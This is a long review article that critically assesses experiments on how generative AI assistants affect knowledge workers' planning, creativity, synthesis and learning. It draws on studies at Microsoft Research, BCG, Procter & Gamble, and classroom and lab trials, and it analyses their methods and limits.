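Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, let people use the AI immediately but made some of them plan first. Each of 297 knowledge workers wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and the other on how a client should introduce hybrid work.

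For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen people used a version that asked what they wanted to say, who would read it and how it should affect the reader. It then offered ways to divide up the analysis and structure the text before producing a draft. The other 144 used a plain version, which they could ask for a draft straight away. Both groups used the plain version for the second brief.

An AI model graded every brief from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, including the argument, the evidence and the clarity of the recommendation. The planning group scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 points higher on the second. These are small differences, at 0.29 and 0.21 when standardised. The difference on the second brief is a carry-over effect, since the group no longer had the questions by then.

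Human raters graded 107 of the briefs and saw a larger advantage for the planning group, about 0.4 points on both. They rated that group furthest ahead on feasibility. But they saw the briefs with their original headings and lists, and the planning group had used more headings. The AI model graded plain text, and its scores agreed only moderately with the human ones. The true advantage could be anywhere between the two estimates.

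The planning group also wrote clearer and better-structured prompts for the second brief, scoring 14.4 out of 39 compared with 11.1, which may explain why its briefs were still better. However, people wrote the second brief in the same session and still had the AI. The carry-over therefore shows that they used the AI better for a short time, but it doesn't show that they became better at writing without it.

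Many people avoided planning when they could. For the second brief, 37% of the planning group and 44% of the others copied much of the task's wording into a prompt, even though the best briefs could win a £20 bonus.

Three days later, the researchers asked people what their briefs had been about. In the planning group, 65% remembered the topic of the first brief and 54% the topic of the second, compared with 46% and 38% in the other group. But only about half of the participants replied, and the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of remembering the first topic could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 21 times as high in the planning group. The test was also easy, because people only had to name the topics, in either order. The transport analyst would need to remember much more than "congestion charging" to answer a councillor's questions.

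The planning group spent almost 28 minutes on the first brief, while the other group spent just over 16. Kewenig and colleagues found the same advantage in quality after adjusting for time. But this adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the extra time, because the questions made people take longer. A better test would have included a third group with extra time and no questions. The researchers also did not register their analyses in advance.

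### Feedback on one's own AI use

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier and colleagues tested a form of friction other than a delay or a plan. The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems, then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could ask an assistant for a hint, an intermediate result or the complete answer.

After each problem, some people read a short AI-written comment on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked it out alone or with hints, but only 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both the comments and the points.

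| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of someone asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about 50%. It seems to have worked partly by weakening a habit. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points made people use the assistant less, but they didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

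The researchers preregistered this experiment, but the evidence that the feedback helped is borderline. Their one-sided tests gave *p*-values of 0.026 and 0.030, which would have been about 0.05 and 0.06 in two-sided tests. People who received feedback did about as well as people who had practised without AI. Having the AI without feedback did not significantly lower scores, so there was little harm for the feedback to prevent.

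Fraction problems are very different from policy briefs. When someone asks for help with a brief, an assistant can't easily tell from the request how much of the judgement they are handing over.

### Thinking first or any delay

When people do better after a delay, the benefit could come from what they thought about during it. The delay itself might also help by making people more careful or less willing to accept the first answer. Su and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Park and co-authors in which people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it responded slowly.

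The time-matched group offers some support for the second explanation. It spent about as long writing as the engagement group, copied about as much from the AI and diagnosed about as many flawed passages. The engagement group's main advantages were sending more prompts and judging the passages almost three minutes faster. Both differences were statistically significant, but the separate recruitment or the unlocking problems could also explain them.

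But many people in the time-matched group probably thought about the topic even if they hadn't written down a position, because they had the sources, an essay to write and an assistant that offered guidance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a tool should check that people have taken a position than about whether thinking first helps.

The same problem affects the study by Zhi and colleagues, in which people with late access spent the first 20 minutes reading and writing. Kewenig and colleagues got better briefs without withholding the AI, which suggests that a delay isn't necessary, but their questions added 11 minutes of work. They also cite *Think First, ChatGPT Later* (2026), in which Wong and Qiu required some students to generate ideas before consulting an AI. These students had no immediate advantage but made the largest gains on a later task without AI. This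 fits the idea that the benefit comes from practice at generating ideas. A study that looks only at the work people produce with AI could miss that benefit.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to one of three tasks during a 10-minute wait for the AI: doing an unrelated puzzle, reading the documents, or reading them and writing down a position. If the puzzle group improved as much as the others, the delay alone would be enough. That seems unlikely, because they would learn nothing about the documents from the puzzle. It is less clear whether writing down a position helps more than reading alone. If it doesn't, an employer could use a simple timer instead of software that judges whether an employee has given a good enough reason.

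### Whether people will accept the friction

In the study by Kewenig and colleagues, the planning group rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a higher workload, averaging 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0, though this difference largely disappeared once the questions stopped. If a company chose the version its staff rated more helpful, it would probably get worse briefs.

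Some complaints were reasonable. One person objected to specifying everything "in a short time to meet requirements", and others wanted more help with revising. Someone who has written fifty briefs for the same committee may gain little from describing the reader again.

Friction doesn't always make people dislike a tool, however. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, people in the engagement group reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.2 vs. 4.5 out of 7). But the groups did not differ significantly in frustration, satisfaction with their essays or how much they felt the AI disrupted their writing. In the fractions experiment, people who received feedback reported less mental effort than those who received points for effort. People may accept feedback more easily because they can still get the complete answer whenever they ask.

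Participants in these experiments couldn't easily switch to another tool. Su and colleagues, for example, stopped people from copying text to or from other windows. At work, however, an analyst whose AI assistant is set up to help only after they state a position can open a different chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that students get around such limits when an unrestricted assistant is available, and that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners.

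Friction also takes time, which matters most when time is short. If the analyst has two days for the brief, it seems sensible to read the documents and draft a recommendation before opening the assistant. If the brief is due in an hour, the 10-minute results suggest that the analyst should use the assistant from the start, because getting its help only near the deadline may not be useful.

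## Field experiments inside companies

In a field experiment, researchers randomly give an AI tool to some of a company's employees and compare them with colleagues who don't get it. This can show how people use the tool in their own jobs over weeks or months, when a bad document has consequences. They may ignore it, use it only for emails or let it plan every document. Some field experiments don't resemble ordinary work this closely.

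| Where | People | Time with the AI | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 large firms | 7,137 | Six months | Their normal jobs |
| Technology consulting firm in China | 250 | About a week | Their normal jobs |
| Procter & Gamble | 791 | One day | Proposals for real business problems |
| Boston Consulting Group | 758 | A few timed tasks | Invented cases modelled on real work |

Performance in the two shorter experiments still had consequences for participants. At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the top 20% were mentioned to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus. These participants had much more reason to be careful than people doing paid tasks on a website.

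None of the four papers reports testing people without AI afterwards or asking them questions about the work they had produced. The BCG researchers came closest to measuring a change in skill, because every consultant first did a similar task without AI.

### Six months with Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest and longest of these experiments, which ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm randomly gave some of its participating workers Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, used software records to measure how long people spent on emails, meetings and documents, but never saw the content of any work. Workers who weren't given Copilot could still use tools such as ChatGPT, so the experiment tests the effect of adding Copilot, not of having AI at all.

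Workers used the AI assistant as much or as little as they liked. Over 90% tried it, and the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or earlier work habits did.

The results below are for regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The rows on Word and documents cover only the 2,525 people who regularly used Word before the experiment.

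| | Average before | Change with regular use | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −3.6 | Yes |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.2 | No |
| Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.2 | No |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.07 | No |
| Days to complete a document with co-authors | 12.0 | −3.0 | Yes |
| Days to complete a document alone | 6.6 | About 0 | No |

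The email figure depends on an assumption. Among everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, the average saving was 1.29 hours a week. The researchers attributed all of it to the people whom the offer turned into regular users, who must have made up about 36% of the group:

$$\frac{1.29}{0.36} \approx 3.6$$

If occasional users saved some time too, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

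Dillon and colleagues conclude that people did the same work in less time and did not take on new responsibilities. Their results are mild evidence that workers were not handing over the planning and drafting of whole documents. If many had done so, they would probably have spent less time in Word, but the estimated time rose slightly, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 10%.

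The evidence is only mild because a person can spend as long reading and correcting an AI's draft as writing their own. If the transport analyst accepted Copilot's outline and polished the text for an hour, the records would look the same as if they had planned the brief alone. Workers also used Copilot less in Word than in email or meetings, and the tool was new to all of them.

Workers may well have handed over some reading to Copilot, which can summarise a long email thread or draft a reply. Regular users replied to about as many threads as before in roughly two-thirds of the time, but nobody tested whether they knew less about what their colleagues had written. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. The records don't show whether they used this time for harder thinking, as people who see offloading as a way to free up capacity would hope.

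The researchers' first report on the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggested that teams had moved other work, such as brainstorming, into meetings, which would explain why meetings hadn't become shorter. The later analysis found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which doesn't support this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Better ideas at two companies

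In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors randomly assigned BCG consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. The study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in 2026.

About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They answered up to 18 questions, with tasks such as proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4 and 5.9 for those with GPT-4 and the training, an advantage of 30% to 34% for the GPT-4 groups. The advantage was only 12% to 14% when design students rated the shoe ideas one at a time for creativity.

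For the last question, participants outlined a 2,500-word article that drew together their earlier answers. The researchers say the results were consistent across all 18 questions, so AI users presumably wrote better outlines too. But AI users also reached that question about 20 minutes sooner and had to keep working until time ran out, so they had longer to write the outline.

These gains are weak evidence of how often AI helps at work, because the researchers chose the questions after checking that GPT-4 could answer them well.

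*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes one-day online workshops at Procter & Gamble (P&G) in 2024, in which employees worked on problems from their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone wrote down five ideas, picked one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then graded the proposals without knowing how people had worked.

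| | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 6% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 10% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance.

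The first five ideas were already better, so the improvement didn't come only from better writing. But the AI may have done much of the thinking. In many participants' proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged, though other participants kept none of its text. The researchers point out that someone can keep a lot of AI text after many rounds of prompting and checking.

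### Choosing an idea and crossing specialisms

People at P&G were worse at choosing among their ideas when they had AI. According to the journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs without AI picked the idea that experts rated highest about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would pick the top-rated idea 20% of the time. AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

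The researchers suggest that the AI's agreeable replies may have made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't come up with them alone. The experiment didn't test either explanation. If the second is right, it would matter for the transport analyst, who has to choose an option and defend it to councillors.

AI also reduced the differences between specialists. When employees worked alone without it, the company's researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketable ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. The experimenters see this as a way of breaking down barriers between departments, and it probably is useful for someone who has no colleague to ask. But a company that asks both departments separately now gets less variety than before.

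We don't know whether the commercial staff learned any of the technical knowledge in their proposals. The researchers themselves ask whether AI helps people's knowledge grow or only gives them temporary access to expertise.

### Reconciling a spreadsheet with interviews

The other 373 BCG consultants did a task much closer to synthesis: they used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend one of a fictional company's brands. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the numbers meant. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The 244 consultants who had AI were apparently the ones researchers later sorted into cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators.

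| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time, minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

This is some of the best evidence that AI can make experienced professionals worse at combining sources. The consultants were randomly assigned, so the result can't be explained by weaker consultants choosing to rely on the AI. They all had reason to do well.

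The training didn't help and may have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Consultants who had just learned how to get more out of GPT-4 may have trusted it more, and they did spend less time on the case.

A manager would have had trouble spotting the mistakes. Graders who hadn't been told the right answer gave AI users higher marks for persuasiveness and coherence even when the recommendation was wrong. By a rough calculation from the paper's results, wrong recommendations by AI users scored about 7 out of 10, compared with 6 for correct ones by people without AI. Only about 20 people got the answer wrong without AI, so the first figure is imprecise, but it suggests that good writing is weak evidence that someone has reconciled the sources.

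The experiment doesn't show why people went wrong. Some may have skimmed the interviews because GPT-4 had already given them an answer. Others may have read the interviews and noticed the problem, but GPT-4 persuaded them to dismiss it. Asking participants a few questions about the interviews afterwards would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and current models would probably solve this case. But the 60% and 71% also reflect how people behave when an assistant is wrong. People in the experiment with YouTube videos still accepted many false answers from a much newer model.

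### Whether metacognition decides who benefits

Some workers may get more out of an assistant because they are better at noticing what they don't know. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*. In August 2023, they gave ChatGPT accounts to a randomly chosen half of 250 employees at the Chinese consulting firm.

After about a week, supervisors who didn't know about the experiment rated the employees' creativity from 1 to 5. Those with ChatGPT averaged 4.1 and the others 3.1, a very large difference (*d* = 1.25). The difference was much smaller when outside raters judged everyone's suggestions for protecting employees' privacy at work. The ChatGPT group scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on both novelty and usefulness, and the usefulness result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other differences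 between employees. Employees with ChatGPT accounts could presumably have asked it for suggestions, so even these ratings may partly measure the AI's creativity.

The researchers also asked employees how often they used metacognitive strategies, such as keeping track of how well their approach was working. Among employees who said they used these strategies often, those with ChatGPT rated their access to "cognitive job resources" 1.0 points higher on a five-point scale than those without it. These resources include useful information and chances to switch tasks or take a mental break. Among employees who used the strategies less, the difference was only 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

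Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increases creativity especially for people with strong metacognitive strategies. Their evidence for this is indirect. They showed that metacognition was linked to how many resources people gained from ChatGPT, and that people with more resources got higher creativity ratings. But this route accounts for only about a sixth of ChatGPT's effect on the supervisors' ratings:

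$$\frac{0.14}{0.84} \approx 0.17$$

Most of the benefit therefore came about in some other way, which may have nothing to do with metacognition.

Employees also rated their own metacognition after the week with ChatGPT, so the experience could have influenced their answers, although it is reassuring that the two groups' average ratings were similar. The researchers couldn't assign metacognition at random, and people who plan carefully may also be more experienced or more motivated. Training people in metacognition, as the paper recommends, might help, but the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues is better evidence that it would, because its researchers chose who had to plan.

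In an article for Rice University's business school, Pett warns that heavy reliance on AI could weaken the skills behind creativity. This experiment didn't test that possibility.

### When an agent does the whole task

All four experiments used assistants that mostly answered one request at a time. An AI agent can instead take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools, so someone who gives it a whole task may hand over planning and synthesis without deciding to. Kewenig and colleagues note that as agents work alone for longer, people get fewer chances to step in, so their first instructions and final checks matter more.

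*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on 16 long tasks involving skills such as data analysis, writing and design. It was not a company trial, but it shows how delegating a whole task can differ from getting help with part of it. People who fitted AI into their usual way of working were 24% faster, while those who used it to automate the work were 18% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The agents took at least 88% less time than people, but their work was worse and sometimes included invented data.

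Agents have improved a great deal since then, so people probably lose less time to debugging now. That makes delegating a whole task more attractive, but it also removes one of the few occasions when workers had to look closely at how the agent did the work.

Software developers were among the first to delegate whole tasks to AI, and they leave public records of their work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses 28 months of these records from the code-sharing site GitHub to study which programming languages developers produce code in when they work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The records can show which code the agent helped write, but not whether a developer who starts publishing code in a new language has learned it or only approved what the agent wrote.

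## Experiments that take the AI away

Taking the AI away and testing what a developer can do alone is the simplest way to find out whether they have learned a new language or only approved an agent's code. Many studies that do this didn't also test people before they used the AI, so they can't distinguish losing a skill from failing to gain one. Most gave people the AI for only a few minutes.

| Task | People | Unaided test beforehand | Time with the AI | Wait before the final test |
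|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for everyday objects | 460 | No | Three rounds of two minutes | One minute |
| Word puzzles | 640 | No | Three rounds of one minute | One minute |
| Uses for objects, and product ideas | 61 | Yes | Five days | One day, then about a month |
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | No | 12 problems | None |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | Three easy problems | 11 problems | None |
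| Reading questions | 168 | One easy question | Five questions | None |
| Colonoscopies | 19 doctors | Yes | Three months | None |

### Creative tasks after a few minutes of help

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested divergent thinking (coming up with many ideas) and convergent thinking (finding the one that fits).

To test divergent thinking, the experiment had people list unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. One group saw seven ready-made ideas per object from GPT-4o. Another group saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a brainstorming checklist called SCAMPER. A third group had no AI. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for one more object without help.

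In the final round, people who had seen the strategies came up with ideas that were less original than those of people who had never had AI (*p* = 0.009). Each person's ideas were also more similar to one another. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from those without AI, and all three groups listed about the same number of ideas.

The ready-made ideas may have had little lasting effect because people made little use of them. A scoring model trained on human ratings scored the AI's ideas almost half a point higher for originality than the ideas people submitted, on a five-point scale. People also submitted only about five ideas per round, although they could have copied all seven from the screen.

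In the test of convergent thinking, people had a minute to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Those who had received associated words as hints on three puzzles later did worse on two unaided puzzles than people without AI. The difference was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The analysis seems to have treated each person's two answers as if they came from different people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. People who had received the answers instead of hints did about as well as those without AI.

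Maier and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI assistance lowered later creativity, but the drop was significant only for the coaching versions. Even that drop doesn't establish that people lost skill or missed out on learning. Without a first test, we can't tell whether the coached groups got worse or the others improved, and a few minutes is very little time for either. Kumar and colleagues point out that the coaching was wordier than the answers and may have tired people out.

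The task with objects resembles the loosest kind of brainstorming, since the ideas didn't have to be practical, whereas the transport analyst's options have to be legal and affordable. The word puzzles have almost nothing in common with synthesis, because each has one correct answer and there are no sources to weigh.

### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave people more time to get used to AI help. For five days, 31 students used ChatGPT for creative tasks while 30 others worked alone. Each day, both groups had three minutes to list uses for an object and unlimited time for a product problem, such as devising new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked unaided the day before and the day after. A month later, they listed uses for a sponge, again without AI.

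The table shows the results for the lists of uses. Novelty and usefulness are totals for each student's list, and similarity compares the ideas within each group.

| | Day 1, unaided | Day 6, one group with ChatGPT | Day 7, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, no ChatGPT | 7.5 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Novelty, ChatGPT group | 8.8 | 39.8 | 17.6 |
| Usefulness, no ChatGPT | 29.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| Usefulness, ChatGPT group | 34.4 | 51.9 | 26.7 |
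| Similarity, no ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Similarity, ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The students lost most of their advantage without ChatGPT, but they did not fall behind the others. Between the two unaided days, novelty scores rose by 8.8 points in the ChatGPT group and 5.5 in the other, so that measure shows no sign of eroded skills or forgone learning. Usefulness scores fell by 7.6 points in the ChatGPT group and 2.7 in the other, but in such a small study that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's text reports no difference in creativity after a month, although one of its tables shows the ChatGPT group significantly ahead on novelty.

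Pulse Nigeria's headline, *Using ChatGPT Could Permanently Damage Your Creativity, New Study Claims* (2026), is misleading. Former ChatGPT users were about as creative as people who had never had it, and a one-month follow-up is too short to show permanent damage.

After a month, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 among the others. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but don't explain how they tested it. With five or six ideas from each of 31 people, there are more than 10,000 pairs of ideas, and one person with a favourite theme affects hundreds of them. If the test treated the pairs as independent, it would make a small difference look far more certain than it is.

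The gap in similarity also changed oddly over time. It was 0.15 on the last day with ChatGPT, 0.03 the next day and 0.06 a month later. If the gap came from a fading habit, it should not have grown again. Students listed uses for just one object each day, so some of the variation may come from the objects. Another measure, of how widely the ideas were spread, showed no difference between the groups on day 7.

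Nguyen and colleagues cite the version published in 2026, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, as evidence that homogenisation persists after people stop using AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike*, a review and meta-analysis, also suggests that homogenisation may persist. The review found stronger homogenisation when a task limits which ideas make sense, as writing a policy brief does.

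People plausibly keep some of an assistant's patterns after they stop using it. Someone who has watched ChatGPT sort the uses of a brick into the same few categories may go on to think of uses for a sponge in those categories. Kumar and colleagues found something similar after people had seen strategies, but not after they had seen ready-made ideas. This is only weak evidence that brainstorming at work will produce narrower lists of options, but it is a reason to watch for them. A narrower range of ideas also wouldn't necessarily mean that people had lost skill, since each person may be as inventive as before.

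### Essays and cover letters

The evidence for a lasting effect in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues, comes from the final session. Only 18 of the 54 participants remained, and only some of them switched from using ChatGPT to writing unaided. This was their first unaided essay in the study, whereas the unaided group had already written three, so some of the difference in brain activity could reflect practice. The study didn't test participants' unaided writing at the start, so it can't show that using ChatGPT weakened their skills. It would show that they missed out on learning only if the unaided group had become better writers, which brain recordings can't establish.

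Margondai and colleagues report that in the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. This happened after one essay, so it can't be the result of a debt that built up over several. They treat the study as suggestive at most and cite a published comment by Kohrs and co-authors (2026) that documents problems with its analysis and reporting. The quoting result is a warning for an analyst who must answer questions about a brief, but the essay writers weren't reconciling conflicting documents.

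Practice with AI can also improve unaided writing. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment, apparently the preprint by Lira and co-authors mentioned earlier, in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them high-quality AI-generated examples. They put less effort into practice than others did, but later wrote better letters without AI. They outperformed people who had practised with web search and even those who had received personal feedback from human editors.

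This is the opposite of forgone learning, at least compared with those other ways of practising. Cover letters are well suited to learning from examples because they follow a familiar form and most of what makes one good is visible on the page. A new analyst could probably learn to open a policy brief the same way. A finished brief is a poorer guide to synthesis because it doesn't show which documents the writer rejected or why.

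### Giving up sooner

Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation, study shows* brought another set of experiments to wide attention in October 2026. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited people through Prolific to solve problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

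People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers therefore used skipping as a measure of persistence.

| | Solved, AI removed | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading questions | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

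All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by asking the AI for answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a short unaided test, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

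Part of each gap comes from skipped problems, which count as unsolved. On the reading questions, people who had lost the AI solved about 83% of the problems they attempted, compared with 90% for the others. So roughly half of the 13-point gap comes from skipping.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for participants who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had similar scores on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so some other difference could explain the result.

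The researchers also compared each person's final score with their first. It fell by 11 points among the 189 people who had asked for answers, but rose by 5 points among the 82 who had asked for hints and by 11 among the 37 who had not used the AI. The average change for the whole AI group was therefore

$$\frac{189\times(-11)+82\times5+37\times11}{308}\approx-4 \text{ points}$$

The group without AI improved by 1 point. It would be a mistake to read the result as mostly erosion with a little forgone learning, because the first test had only three easy problems, meant to screen people, and doesn't provide a reliable starting level. It is also hard to believe that people forgot how to add fractions in ten minutes. A temporary drop in effort, which is neither erosion nor forgone learning, is a more likely explanation.

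Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower by comparison, or that people who rely on AI don't find out what they can do alone, but they tested neither idea. People may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. The researchers tried to allow for this by taking a sidebar away from the other group too, but few people would have missed it much, because it contained only worked solutions they had already seen or, in the reading experiment, general test-taking tips.

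Whether people expect a test may also matter. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes experiments by Grinschgl and co-authors in which offloading lowered performance on an unexpected memory test. When people had to offload but knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared. An analyst who expects questions from a councillor may therefore pay more attention than one who doesn't.

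The reading experiment is the closest of the three to synthesis, although each question had a correct answer and participants didn't have to explain why two sources disagreed. It suggests that an analyst whose assistant stops working halfway through a brief might give up sooner on a difficult comparison. But participants could skip questions without losing pay, which an analyst can't do, and the researchers don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

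### Answers, hints and new skills

Direct answers seem to have done the most harm in the fractions experiment, while Kumar and colleagues found significant harm only from guidance. The tasks may explain the difference. Solving fractions takes a method, which people can practise with a hint but miss if they see only the answer. Word puzzles have no method that carries over as easily, and a list of associated words may just be more to read. The guidance in Kumar and colleagues' study was also the same whatever a person was stuck on, whereas people working on fractions could ask the assistant about their own difficulty.

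The high-school mathematics trial by Bastani and co-authors, mentioned earlier, fits the results for fractions. The AI that gave answers reduced students' learning, while the tutor that withheld them did not. Maier and colleagues add that the students did not notice the unrestricted AI had hurt their later performance, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

The assistant in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues did no significant harm even without extra feedback, perhaps because it gave only guidance unless people explicitly asked for more. The assistant in the experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues gave an answer to anyone who typed "answer?". So AI may harm the same kind of practice a lot or hardly at all, depending on how easily people can get it to do the work for them.

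The school results probably apply best to new recruits. Someone who has never reconciled two revenue forecasts may learn little from reading an assistant's conclusion, and more from asking it which assumptions to compare. However, a mathematics exam has correct answers and a teacher can see which skill is missing, while a manager may not notice for years that a junior analyst has never learned to weigh evidence.

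### Programmers and the code they produce

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). According to *The Comprehension Gap*, those who had AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated writing the code. This means they learned less about the new library. The study didn't measure a decline in any skill they already had. Kewenig and colleagues note that some ways of working with the AI preserved learning, but the developers chose for themselves how to work with it.

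This is much like an experienced analyst taking on a new subject. Someone who has written many briefs on parking could ask an AI assistant to explain road pricing and still know how to write a brief, but they might learn less about road pricing than from reading the documents.

*The Comprehension Gap* reports a November 2026 experiment on whether people understand the code they have just produced. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. They then looked for errors that the experimenter had planted in all three programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

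On average, people finished this search for errors 20% faster in the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. The researchers had not told them about the search beforehand, so they had no special reason to study the code as they worked. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. But people had also spent less time on the code they produced with the chatbot, which may partly explain why they understood it less well.

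The experiment had one session and no initial test of people's ability to find errors. It measured their understanding of one piece of work, so it does not show that they lost skill or missed out on learning.

The amount of work people delegate may also matter. *The Comprehension Gap* cites a study by Balepur and co-authors in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about their own code and its purpose. Both groups had AI, so the result doesn't show how either tool compares with working unaided.

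An analyst may have a similar problem with an AI-written brief. If a source document turns out to be wrong, an analyst who did the synthesis will probably know which parts of the argument depend on it, while one who only approved the brief may have to trace the argument from the beginning. A brief also has no equivalent of a planted error that everyone agrees is wrong, so the analyst may never find out which parts they failed to understand.

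### Doctors with an established skill

The doctors in the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and co-authors already had the skill, so the fall of about a fifth in their unaided detection rate would indicate that the skill had eroded if the patients and working conditions had been comparable. But the patients differed, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without the tool.

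Margondai and colleagues raise two further doubts. First, the study did not report withdrawal times, the time doctors spent examining the bowel while removing the instrument. If doctors worked faster in the second period, they may have found fewer growths without having lost any skill. Second, an earlier trial by Ladabaum and co-authors found that the same class of AI tools didn't improve detection. That makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on them, although people can rely on a tool that isn't helping.

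Three months is a much more realistic period than ten minutes for an office worker to lose a skill. But finding a growth on a screen takes trained attention, and doctors do it many times a week, while synthesis happens less often and varies more from one task to the next. We can't tell from the colonoscopy study whether an analyst would lose the skill sooner because they practise it less, or keep more of it because related work, such as arguing with colleagues about evidence, also exercises it.

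Kewenig and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Ehsan and co-authors of another high-stakes workplace. Early gains from AI there hid a weakening of expert judgement that only later became apparent as skill atrophy. Judgement is closer to what the analyst needs, and a problem that takes this long to appear would go undetected in nearly all the experiments described here.

### Publication bias

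Kewenig and colleagues warn that it is too early for an overall verdict on AI and learning, because results differ greatly between studies and because of publication bias, in which studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find little. They cite *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Bartoš, Bujak and co-authors that analyses existing meta-analyses. They also note that most of the evidence comes from education, not from knowledge work.

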